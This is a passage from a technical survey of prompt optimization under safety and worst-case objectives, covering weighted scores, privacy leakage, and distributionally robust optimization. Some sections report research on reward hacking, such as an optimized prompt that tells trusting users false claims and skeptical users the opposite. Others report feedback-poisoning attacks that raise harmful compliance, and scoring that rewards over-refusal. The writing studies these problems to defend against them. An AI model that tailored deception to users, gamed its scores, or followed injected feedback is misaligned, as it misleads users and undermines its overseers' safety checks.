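Orthography shows the trade-off most clearly. With equal weights, the winning prompt scored 0.61 on the task and 0.933 on safety. With all the weight on the task, the winner scored 0.71 and 0.440. (The text and table in *Survival of the Safest* appear to define the weight in opposite directions, so this reading follows the scores.) Sinha and colleagues also published the scores of the runners-up, which makes it possible to work out which prompt would win at other weights:

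| Weight on safety | Task score of winner | Safety score of winner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.71 | 0.440 |
| 5% to 27% | 0.69 | 0.800 |
| 27% to 35% | 0.68 | 0.827 |
| 35% to 48% | 0.64 | 0.900 |
| Above 48% | 0.61 | 0.933 |

Giving safety a weight slightly above 5% achieves most of the safety gain here, raising the safety score by 36 points and lowering the task score by two. The task had only about 50 test examples, so its scores have a standard error of six or seven points. This makes the exact boundaries uncertain, but the large gap in safety is not in doubt.

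The safety score penalizes unsafe answers but not refusals of harmless requests. The instructions to the model that suggests safety improvements treat a refusal as a success, and the evaluation includes no harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A prompt could therefore reach 0.933 partly by making the prompted model refuse too much, and only the narrow task score would limit this.

In the running example, giving the hazardous class more weight changes the average in the same way as adding hazardous requests to the validation set, so prompt B again wins once that class carries more than about 3.5% of the weight. But unlike adding requests, weighting provides no new information about how the prompts handle hazardous cases. If three of 300 requests are hazardous and together carry half the weight, each one moves the total by almost 17 points. Prompt A would still beat B about one time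 in ten by chance, depending on which requests were sampled.

A weighted sum is still an average, so enough improvement on ordinary requests can make up for a loss on hazardous ones. Suppose the weight on hazardous requests is 10%. B beats A by 93.2% to 89.5%, as intended. Then the search finds prompt D, which handles 98% of ordinary requests and 55% of hazardous ones. D wins with 93.7%, although it fails 45 of the 100 hazardous requests and B fails five. Raising the weight above 11.1% would put B back in front, but only until the search finds another prompt with a different balance, which a developer can't foresee when setting the weight. A hard limit on the hazardous failure rate would rule out D regardless of its score on ordinary requests.

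### Privacy as part of the score

The same thing can happen in practice. In the original PAPILLON experiments, Li and colleagues did include leakage in the score. They used MIPROv2 to maximize

$$\frac{\text{quality} - \text{leakage} + \text{well-formedness}}{2},$$

where the last term checks that the rewrite is a proper prompt. Leakage fell for four of the six local models, by as much as 25 points for Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.2-1B it rose by 11.5 points, from 27.8% to 39.3%. Answer quality rose by 16.8 points, though, so the difference between quality and leakage improved by 5.3 points. By this score the new prompts were an improvement, even though they sent more private details to the outside model.

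Three of the local models also appear in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, where the score did not include leakage. Both sets of experiments used the same 237 test requests.

| Local model | Leakage in the score: before → after | Leakage not in the score: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.8% → 39.3% | 44.5% → 33.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% → 24.9% | 29.1% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% → 7.5% | 24.9% → 35.8% |

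For the two smaller models, leakage fell when it was unscored and rose when it was scored. The largest model showed the reverse. The two experiments used different optimizers and training requests, and their starting values differed, so the results don't show that scoring leakage is counterproductive. But the table is good evidence that including leakage in the score with a fixed weight doesn't guarantee less leakage.

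The weight given to leakage can also determine which kind of system scores best. Li and colleagues tried deleting every marked private detail before sending the request. This preserved answer quality on 77.2% of requests and, by construction, leaked nothing. Their best optimized system preserved quality on 85.5% and leaked 7.5%. Subtracting leakage from quality gives 77.2 for deletion and 78.0 for the optimized system, but deletion would score higher if leakage were weighted over about 11% more than quality.

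GEPA's privacy task, PUPA, uses the same kind of system and is named after Li and colleagues' dataset. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA's reflecting model the quality and leakage scores separately, but GEPA selected prompts by the combined score. According to *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026), the combined score is the mean of answer quality and one minus leakage, so quality and leakage each count for half.

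Quality can't exceed 100%, so GEPA's score of 94.47 with GPT-4.1 Mini means that its prompts leaked at most about 11%. The seed prompt's score of 78.57 could reflect any leakage from 0% to 43%, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better privacy.

Dumitrescu and colleagues reran GEPA's prompts and reported the two halves separately for both GEPA and their own optimizer, ReAPO. ReAPO is an agent that tests a prompt, reads the failures and revises it, without keeping a large pool of candidates.

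| Model running the prompts | Optimizer | Leakage | Answer quality | PUPA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA | 6.1% | 92.0% | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | ReAPO | 11.1% | 93.8% | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GEPA | 13.1% | 94.0% | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAPO | 3.9% | 95.8% | 95.9 |

Both optimizers had worked with GPT-4.1 Mini. When Qwen3.5-9B ran GEPA's prompts instead, leakage more than doubled, but the combined score fell by only 2.5 points because quality rose. A developer who watched only the combined score could easily accept that change. ReAPO's prompts leaked less on the new model. Dumitrescu and colleagues attribute this to how ReAPO's prompts state a strict privacy rule for the outgoing request separately from the instructions about answering well, while GEPA's prompts mix the two.

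Separate scores also help some optimizers during the search. When ReAPO received separate judgments of quality and leakage instead of only the combined PUPA score, its result rose from 84.2 to 91.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini writing the prompts and from 85.3 to 93.1 with GPT-5. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 93.3 from the combined score alone, so a more capable model can apparently infer from the outputs whether quality or leakage needs improvement.

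Leakage is an average even when it is reported separately. If a request contains ten private details and the system leaks only a passport number, the leakage for that request is 10%, the same as if it had leaked only the name of the user's employer. An average of 6.1% could mean that many requests leaked a little, or that about 6% of them leaked everything. Assessing worst-case safety would require the share of requests that leak anything serious, which the PUPA score doesn't include.

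Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, found much worse leakage when they used PAPILLON's official script to reoptimize it for two newer small models. On 600 real requests, the system sent 78.8% of the marked identifiers to the outside model with Gemma4 and 59.1% with Qwen3.5. With Gemma4, the system preserved answer quality on 87.0% of requests, compared with 87.7% when Gemma4 answered alone and sent nothing out, so leaking most of the private details brought no measurable gain in quality. The paper doesn't report leakage before optimization, so it is unclear whether the optimizer caused the problem or failed to fix it.

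### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

A score that rewards something nobody wants is worse than an incomplete one, and a better optimizer then does more damage. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with scores that had deliberate flaws. They built three environments:

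- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The score rewarded following the hint where there was one, and answering correctly elsewhere.
- **Advice to simulated users.** The users asked about false or speculative ideas, and notes from past conversations showed whether each user tended to trust AI advice or check it. The score rewarded agreeing with the trusting users.
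- **Word chains.** The model linked words through common phrases and then criticized its own links. The grader read this criticism, so a model that admitted a weak link could lose points.

GEPA found the flaws and usually wrote instructions for exploiting them into its prompts. One optimized prompt for the advice task told the model to search the notes for signs of trust and classify the user as a skeptic or a believer. The model was then supposed to tell skeptics that there was no scientific evidence for their suspicion, and tell believers that the suspicion was true, with technical-sounding claims in support.

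Reinforcement learning can teach a model the same exploits, but it stores them in the weights, where people can't simply read them. Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models that exploited the scores about as often after reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts that often caused exploits described them openly. In all three environments, the trained models mentioned the exploits less consistently in their written reasoning.

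Developers can also delete a readable instruction. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove only the passages that described unwanted behaviour. The models then exploited the scores less and kept the legitimate gains from optimization. In the advice example, the edited prompt kept the instructions to cite evidence and recommend professional help, but not the one to sort users by how trusting they were. The flawed score should drop after such an edit because it rewarded the removed behaviour, so a developer has to judge the result by another measure. In a few cases, leftover phrases still led the models to exploit the scores somewhat, though less than the full prompt had.

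An optimization run returns a single prompt, which a person can read in full before anyone uses it. This is an advantage over changing a model's weights. How much reading the prompt helps with worst-case safety depends on whether signs of the failure are visible in it.

Reading the optimized prompt doesn't always reveal the problem. If the task model already exploits the score before optimization, the prompt doesn't need an instruction to do so. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task, where the model often skipped the self-criticism from the start. Harmless-looking text can also do damage, as GEPA's trivia about honey and dolphins did. When safety gets worse because it was unscored, the prompt may contain no bad instruction. Sinha and colleagues print a prompt for questions about colors that their method optimized for the task alone. It contains a short instruction and a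 worked example, and nothing in it looks dangerous. If such a prompt weakens a model's refusals, only a test with harmful requests will reveal it.

The three environments also rewarded the unwanted behaviour often, so GEPA had many chances to detect the pattern and state it in the prompt. An exploit that is rewarded on one request in a thousand might never appear in the prompt as a clear rule.

### Corrupted data and feedback

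Those scores were flawed by design. An attacker could deliberately introduce such a flaw or corrupt the examples the optimizer learns from. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared these two attacks. They optimized a system prompt for GPT-4.1 over 50 steps, mostly with TextGrad, an optimizer that revises prompts using written criticism. They then measured how often the model complied with 300 unseen harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

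| Training requests and feedback | Harmful compliance at the start | Highest rate at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, harmfulness score presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful requests containing false feedback, helpfulness score | 7% | 30% |
| Same attack, with the limits of each request clearly marked | 7% | 15% |
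| Mostly harmless requests, 10% of the data from the attacker, helpfulness score | 8% | 18% |

When the score measured helpfulness, harmful requests alone did not reduce safety. The optimizer responded to the first batch by writing a prompt that put safety first, and compliance with harmful requests fell slightly. But when the researchers secretly corrupted the feedback, replacing the helpfulness score with one that rewarded harmful answers, compliance rose to 54%. It reached 53% with Trace, a quite different optimizer.

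The second row may matter most to ordinary developers, because nobody tampered with the feedback. Zhao and colleagues only replaced the helpfulness score with a correctness score from the same scoring model, and the highest compliance rate rose from 5% to 27%. They attribute this to the helpfulness score partly reflecting harmlessness, which the correctness score doesn't. A developer could easily choose a correctness score for good reasons and unknowingly lose that protection. However, all the training requests in this run were harmful, and they did not test the correctness score on mostly harmless traffic, where the effect might be much smaller.

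The false-feedback attack requires no access to the scoring system, only a way to get text into the requests. It worked less well when most of the data was harmless, but compliance still more than doubled. Clearly marking where each request begins and ends helped the optimizer distinguish a user's text from real feedback. This defence cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without lowering the average helpfulness score. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but it isn't enough on its own because some of the increase remains.

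All the increases compare the starting rate with the worst of 50 steps. This is reasonable for a safety study, because a developer might stop at any step, but it overstates the harm from a typical step. Zhao and colleagues didn't test GEPA, though an attacker's text could plausibly reach its reflecting model in the same way.

Developers can check for this kind of damage by testing the returned prompt on harmful requests that the optimizer never saw and scoring the results with a separate system. A jump from 7% to 54% would be obvious with 50 requests. A rise from 7% to 15%, the level that remained after the defence, is harder to detect because the difference is less than two standard errors with 100 requests per prompt and about three with 300.

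## The mathematics of optimizing for the worst distribution or group

A weighted safety score fixes the weight of hazardous requests in advance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead scores each prompt under the weights that are worst for it, within set limits. Whether this protects rare requests depends almost entirely on those limits. Under some of the best-known ones, DRO selects the same prompt as optimizing the plain average.

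### A game against an adversary

DRO chooses the prompt

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(p,x)].$$

The prompt optimizer chooses $p$ in the outer problem, and the adversary chooses $Q$ from the ambiguity set in the inner problem. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. More recent work usually builds the ambiguity set around observed data.

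In prompt optimization, the observed data are the $n$ requests in the validation set, with losses $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ under a given prompt. A reweighting adversary chooses nonnegative weights $r_i$ that average 1 to make $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \ell_i$ as large as possible. If every weight must be 1, this is the ordinary average. If there is no further limit on the weights, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst request, and nearly all prompts look equally bad. Useful ambiguity sets let the weights vary, but only within limits.

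An f-divergence ball limits how far the weights can stray from 1 overall. As Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, define it, the limit uses a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and a radius $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i) \le \delta.$$

Taking $f(r) = r\log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The adversary's best weights then grow exponentially with the loss, $r_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the value that makes the divergence equal the radius.

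Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts a cap on each weight instead, $r_i \le 1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 10%, no request can count for more than ten ordinary ones. The adversary does best by giving the worst tenth of requests the maximum weight and the rest none, which is why CVaR equals the mean loss over the worst fraction $\beta$. The same number comes out of a search over a single threshold $\eta$,

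$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\},$$

and this form is easier to compute with when losses are continuous.

Group DRO ties the weights together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into known groups and let the adversary change only the share $q_g$ of each group. Writing $L_g(p)$ for the mean loss in group $g$,

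$$\max_{q}\sum_{g} q_g L_g(p) = \max_{g} L_g(p),$$

because a weighted average is never larger than its largest member. The adversary simply moves everything to the worst group. This allows very large shifts, but only of a few kinds, and Sagawa and colleagues prefer it to a large divergence ball because the latter can include distributions that nobody would ever meet.

### The group DRO update

Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train neural networks. Their algorithm keeps one weight per group and repeats these steps:

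1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then a random example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The larger the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, taking a step proportional to the group's new weight.

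An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at each round, which was unstable in some trials. Gradual updates are steadier. If the loss is convex in the parameters, averaging the networks from all $T$ steps gives a network whose worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The weight update also works for prompts, but the parameter step doesn't, since a list of prompts has no gradient. The natural replacement is to choose the prompt with the lowest loss under the current weights. In the running example, prompt A fails on 5% of ordinary requests and 60% of hazardous ones, while prompt B fails on 7% of ordinary requests and 5% of hazardous ones. Suppose the weights start at each group's share of real traffic, the step size is 1, and each round uses full group averages instead of single examples.

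| Round | Weight on hazardous requests | Prompt with the lower weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | A |
| 2 | 1.7% | A |
| 3 | 2.9% | A |
| 4 | 5.0% | B |

B then wins 19 rounds in a row. The hazardous weight falls slowly during these rounds because B does slightly worse on ordinary requests. When the weight drops below 3.5%, A wins a single round, the weight jumps, and B starts winning again. The process never settles on one prompt. Over a long run A wins about 3.5% of the rounds, which corresponds to a mixed strategy of sending a random 3.5% of requests to A and the rest to B. Both groups then have a failure rate of 6.93%, slightly better than the 7% for B alone.

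With a short list of prompts there is no need for any of this. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, start from a fixed list of 55 system prompts, score each one on every group, and read off the prompt with the lowest worst-group loss. They also compute the best mixture directly. If $w_i$ is the share of requests that prompt $p_i$ receives, the problem is a linear program:

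$$\min_{w,\,t}\; t \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_i w_i L_g(p_i) \le t \;\text{ for every } g, \qquad \bar{L}(w) \le (1+\epsilon)\,\bar{L}_{\text{avg}},$$

with shares that are non-negative and sum to 1. The number $t$ is a ceiling on the loss of every group. The last condition keeps the mean loss of the mixture, $\bar{L}(w)$, within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the mean loss of the prompt with the best average, so worst-group protection can't cost much average quality.

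A mixture of prompts is less attractive for safety than for answer quality, because each request still goes to one prompt, and a user who gets a refusal can try again until a request reaches the weaker prompt.

### Why fixed weights are not enough

If the adversary ends up at certain weights, could a developer find those weights and use them in an ordinary weighted score? Sagawa and colleagues show that this works when the loss is convex and the possible models form a convex set. It can fail otherwise, and a list of prompts is not a convex set. Take three prompts:

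| Prompt | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Z | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Z has the best worst group, but no weighting of the two columns ever selects it. With equal weights X and Y both average 30%, and any other weighting makes one of them better still. An optimizer with a weighted safety score, or with extra hazardous requests in its validation set, would therefore never return Z, however carefully the developer tuned the weight. (A fair coin toss between X and Y would beat Z, at 30% in both columns, for anyone willing to deploy a coin toss.)

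Fixed weights also did worse than group DRO in practice. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, Sagawa and colleagues got 64.8% accuracy on the worst group when they gave all groups equal total weight, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. On their two image datasets, equal weighting came within about six points of group DRO.

### Right-or-wrong scores and the reweighting theorem

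Hu and colleagues proved that, under 0-1 loss, the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers whose worst-case loss reaches 1 are tied. The proof depends only on which answers are right and which are wrong, so it also applies to prompts.

Suppose a prompt has error rate $e$. With 0-1 loss, the adversary faces only two kinds of request, wrong ones and right ones. Because $f$ is convex, spreading weight evenly over the wrong answers never costs more than spreading it unevenly, and the same goes for the right answers. So the adversary needs only two numbers, a weight $r_1$ for every wrong answer and $r_0$ for every right one, with

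$$e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = 1.$$

The worst-case loss is $s = e\,r_1$, the share of total weight that falls on errors. In the KL case, the adversary raises that share from $e$ to the largest $s$ that satisfies

$$s\log\frac{s}{e} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-e} \le \delta.$$

The only fact about the prompt in this condition is its error rate. Which requests it got wrong has dropped out.

A prompt with a higher error rate $e'$ also has a higher worst-case loss, as long as $s$ is below 1. If $e'$ is already at least $s$, its worst-case loss is higher than $s$ because the adversary can raise any error rate below 1. If $e'$ lies between $e$ and $s$, getting from $e'$ to $s$ is a smaller shift than getting from $e$ to $s$. It uses less than $\delta$, and the adversary can use the rest to go past $s$. Once $s$ reaches 1, all the weight is on errors and the worst-case loss cannot rise further.

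The CVaR version is even shorter. If the errors make up a smaller share than the worst fraction $\beta$, they all fit inside it, and the mean loss there is $e/\beta$. If they make up a larger share, they fill it completely, and the mean loss is 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min\left(1,\; \frac{e}{\beta}\right).$$

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a very pessimistic result" because minimizing CVaR then can't produce a better deterministic classifier than minimizing the average error.

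In the running example, A has an error rate of 5.55% and B 6.98%.

| What the adversary may do | Worst-case loss, A | Worst-case loss, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain average) | 0.056 | 0.070 | A |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.208 | A |
| KL ball, radius 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.429 | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.555 | 0.698 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Choose between ordinary and hazardous requests | 0.60 | 0.07 | B |

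The first five rows don't single out A's 60 failures on hazardous requests, because the adversary can put weight on any error. A has 555 errors and B has 698, so B has the higher worst-case loss. Increasing the radius never makes A look worse than B, because B reaches a worst-case loss of 1 at a KL radius of about 2.66 and A at about 2.89, and beyond that the two tie.

Prompt optimizers very often score answers as right or wrong, for example by whether a math answer matches or whether a guardrail blocks an attack. With such scores, replacing the mean with a KL worst case or a CVaR would make the objective more complicated but select the same prompt or produce a tie. The theorem is therefore relevant to methods such as the one in *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025), which is built on an f-divergence ball.

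The theorem applies to ranking a given set of prompts. A search could well find different prompts if it used the adversary's weights in another way, such as to choose which failures to show the model that writes revisions. But GEPA and ProTeGi already use failures to revise prompts, so the difference may be small.

### What escapes the theorem

Using known groups avoids this problem because the adversary can no longer single out individual errors. To put more weight on A's hazardous failures, it has to put more weight on all hazardous requests, including those A handled correctly. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of structured shift as the remedy, with a limit on how far the group shares can move. The limit still matters because A remains the better choice under small shifts. B becomes better only when the hazardous share can reach about 3.6%, where A's worst loss passes B's 7% loss on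 ordinary requests.

For small shifts, and with $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, Hu and colleagues show that the structured worst case splits into two parts:

$$\bar{L} + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g} P(g)\,\big(L_g - \bar{L}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the ordinary average loss and $P(g)$ is the usual share of group $g$. The second term is the standard deviation of the loss across groups, so the objective penalizes a prompt for uneven performance as well as for high average loss.

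The experiments used simple linear classifiers. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training gave an average error of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst shift in class proportions. Training against an unstructured KL ball made almost no difference (15.4% and 30.4%). Training against the structured shift gave 18.7% and 19.1%, so average error rose by about three percentage points and worst-case error fell by about eleven. On several other datasets, training against the unstructured ball was worse than ordinary training on both measures.

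Graded severity can also help, because the adversary can then favor larger losses, but it doesn't always. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the rule that if at most a fraction $\beta$ of the losses is above zero, CVaR is the mean divided by $\beta$, however much those losses differ. Suppose again that a mishandled hazardous request has a loss of 3 and any other mistake a loss of 1. Over the worst 1% of requests, B does much better than A. Over the worst 10%, which includes every mistake by either prompt, the mean loss is 0.675 for A and 0.708 for B. A wins again, so a developer who picked a 10% tail would get no protection from the severity scores. The ranking switches at a tail of 6.65%.

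Choosing among classifiers at random can also reduce worst-case loss. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every example. Each classifier alone has an average loss of 1 on its worst 10% of examples. Choosing one of the five at random for each query lowers that to 0.2 with the same average accuracy, because the errors are spread over more examples.

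Language models usually sample their answers, so the same thing can happen with a single prompt. One prompt might always fail on the same 5% of requests, while another with the same average might fail on every request 5% of the time. If the optimizer runs each request many times and records how often it fails, the mean loss over the worst 5% of requests is 1 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. If it runs each request once, it records only ones and zeros, and the theorem applies to those scores. The second prompt may not be safer anyway, because a person who keeps resending a dangerous request will probably get through eventually, on any topic.

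### Requests that are not in the sample

Reweighting can't protect against a request that is missing from the sample, because its weight is zero and multiplying by any factor leaves it at zero. In the terms of Kuhn and colleagues, every distribution in a KL ball is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution, so when the reference is a finite sample, the adversary can put weight only on points in that sample. A small random validation set often contains no hazardous requests, and then KL balls, CVaR and any other reweighting protect only against a different mix of ordinary requests.

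Some divergences, such as total variation, let the adversary put weight on entirely new points. The adversary will put that weight on a request that the prompt gets wrong. Since every realistic prompt gets something wrong, all prompts take the same penalty and their ranking doesn't change.

Group DRO has the same gap, because the optimizer can't compute an average loss for a group with no examples. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalization. In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also appears in training and only the proportions change. In domain generalization, the test groups are new, as when a tumour detector trained at a few hospitals is used at another one. Worst-group objectives are designed for subpopulation shift. A new style of jailbreak, or a language missing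 from the validation set, looks much more like domain generalization.

To reach unseen requests, the adversary has to alter inputs instead of reweighting them. A Wasserstein ball allows this. It needs a cost $c(x,x')$ for turning request $x$ into $x'$, such as the number of words changed, and it contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$W(Q,P) = \min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

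where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of matching up requests from $P$ with requests from $Q$. One can picture $P$ and $Q$ as two piles of earth and $W$ as the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

The worst-case ranking can now differ from the average-case ranking even with right-or-wrong scores. Suppose prompt C fails 5 of 100 requests, and another 20 would fail after a change of one word. Prompt D fails 7, and the rest would fail only after changes to at least three words. If the adversary may change 0.1 words per request on average, or ten words in all, it can add ten failures to C, for a total of 15%. It can add at most about 3.3 failures to D, for a total of 10.3%, so D has the better worst case despite its worse average. The fraction is possible because the adversary can move part of a request's probability.

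Hu and colleagues note that Wasserstein sets can protect classifiers against adversarial examples for this reason. For language, a good cost function is hard to choose. Changing one word can turn a request about cakes into one about bombs, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. With a poor cost function, the adversary would either make pointless edits or invent a different request. Even with a good one, the ball covers only the neighbourhood of the sample, so it excludes attacks unlike anything in the validation set unless $\varepsilon$ is so large that every prompt fails.

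### Overfitting the worst group

Even with the right groups, a low worst-group loss on the training data may not carry over to new data. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they applied group DRO to large networks. Their Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water, so a network can do well on average by classifying by background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a water bird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

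| Dataset | Standard training: average loss | Standard training: group DRO | Early stopping: average loss | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photos) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction) | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks learned almost every training example, including those in the smallest groups. Training loss was close to zero in every group, so the adversary had no high-loss group to emphasize, and group DRO helped little or not at all on two of the three datasets. Regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, kept some training losses high enough for group DRO to have an effect. Stopping the training early did this but lowered average accuracy by one to three points. A strong penalty on large network weights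 also worked, at least on the image datasets, where it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and 86.7%.

Prompts should rarely have the same problem, though this is an inference, because Sagawa and colleagues didn't study them. A prompt of a few hundred words can't memorize thousands of examples the way a network can, and prompt optimizers usually end with plenty of errors on their own validation sets. In that sense a prompt has built-in regularization, and the adversary should usually still have nonzero losses to weight.

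Small groups are the exception. If the validation set has only three hazardous requests, a prompt as bad as A will occasionally get them all right. Among 30 such prompts with independent results, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 86%. The measured loss in the hazardous group is then zero, as it was for the large networks, and the optimizer shifts to improving results on ordinary requests. Marchenko and Somov find that such noise can produce apparent worst-group gains on its own. GEPA's long rulebooks might also overfit more than a short instruction, since they have room for rules about particular examples.

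The experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this worry. They took medical and consumer-finance questions, phrased each in 24 ways, varying features such as language and signs of the user's literacy, and had a model grade the answers on three measures of quality. They chose prompts using 20 questions per domain and tested them on 40 others. On the questions used for selection, the prompt with the best worst-group score by definition does at least as well on that score as the prompt with the best average. On the new questions, its worst-group score was higher in only three of ten combinations of model and domain, equal in three and lower in four.

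| Selection method | Worst score on new questions, mean of ten settings (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No added system prompt | 2.50 |
| Best average | 2.20 |
| Best worst group, single prompt | 2.20 |
| Mixture with a limit on average loss | 2.17 |

Choosing the prompt with the best average brought most of the improvement, and choosing a single prompt by its worst group added nothing on balance. The mixture did slightly better than the best-average prompt in eight of ten settings. These scores are for incomplete or unhelpful answers, and many of the prompts on the list had similar aims, so worst-group selection had less room to help than it would with prompts as different as A and B.

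Sagawa and colleagues also tried to account for overfitting in the objective. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. They therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

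A prompt optimizer could use the same formula, but this might backfire. With 297 ordinary requests and three hazardous ones, the added term is about ten times as large for the hazardous group. If $C$ is big enough to matter, the hazardous group is the worst one for nearly every prompt, so the optimizer ranks prompts on only three requests. Collecting more hazardous requests would be more useful.

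### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a list of groups, and the group that fares worst may not be on it. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) show that the errors of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, looked quite different when patients were split by age and race together than by either alone. Listing every such combination in advance quickly becomes impractical.

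Their alternative is to choose a set of attributes $Z$ and a minimum fraction $\alpha$ of the data, then find the worst subpopulation of at least that size that $Z$ can describe. The attributes can be continuous and can even include a text description of the input. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss of cases with attributes $Z$, then the expected loss on the worst subpopulation is the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$ at level $\alpha$.

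This is a CVaR, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, because $\mu(Z)$ is an average over similar cases and so can take values between 0 and 1. If $Z$ records only whether a request is hazardous, the worst subpopulation of at least 10% has an error rate of 10.5% under A and 7% under B. This measure therefore favours B, whereas the plain worst-10% loss favoured A. If $Z$ instead identifies each request and its correct answer, the method reduces to plain CVaR. The attributes have to be detailed enough to separate the dangerous cases but coarse enough that each kind of case occurs more than once.

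Because $\mu(Z)$ cannot be observed directly, the method estimates it by training a predictor of the loss from $Z$ on one part of the data. It then uses the predictions on the rest of the data to estimate the worst tail, correcting for the predictor's errors. A developer can also set the highest acceptable loss, and the method returns the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it. With a limit of 8%, A passes only for subpopulations of about 18% of traffic or more, while B passes at any size when considering only these two groups.

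Li, Namkoong and Xia designed this method to evaluate a finished model, and they doubt that it would work as a training objective for large networks, which can overfit. A prompt on a fixed list counts as a finished system, so an optimizer could in principle use the method to rank candidates. But it would need a separate loss predictor for each candidate and far more validation examples than the 20 to 300 that are common now. The method would still miss a group that is smaller than $\alpha$ or that $Z$ doesn't capture.

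Another approach is to form groups from errors. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort math problems into bins by how often the model being trained has recently solved them, and use a group DRO update to put more weight on the harder bins. With three Qwen3 models, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a good result for training on hard problems, but the method doesn't transfer directly to choosing a safe prompt. If each prompt's own right and wrong answers define its groups, the worst group consists entirely of errors, and every imperfect prompt gets the same worst score. Bins based on the seed prompt's failures would avoid this because they would be the same for all candidates,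 but they would still sort requests by difficulty rather than danger.

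## Experiments with prompt search for robustness

Several research groups have built prompt optimizers designed to maintain performance when the inputs, the mix of tasks or the wording of the prompt changes. They tested these optimizers on work such as sorting reviews, solving arithmetic problems and reading medical charts, but did not measure harmful behaviour. The experiments are still useful for safety because they show whether optimizing for a worst case improves that worst case, and how much it lowers average performance.

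### Prompts tuned on one group of inputs

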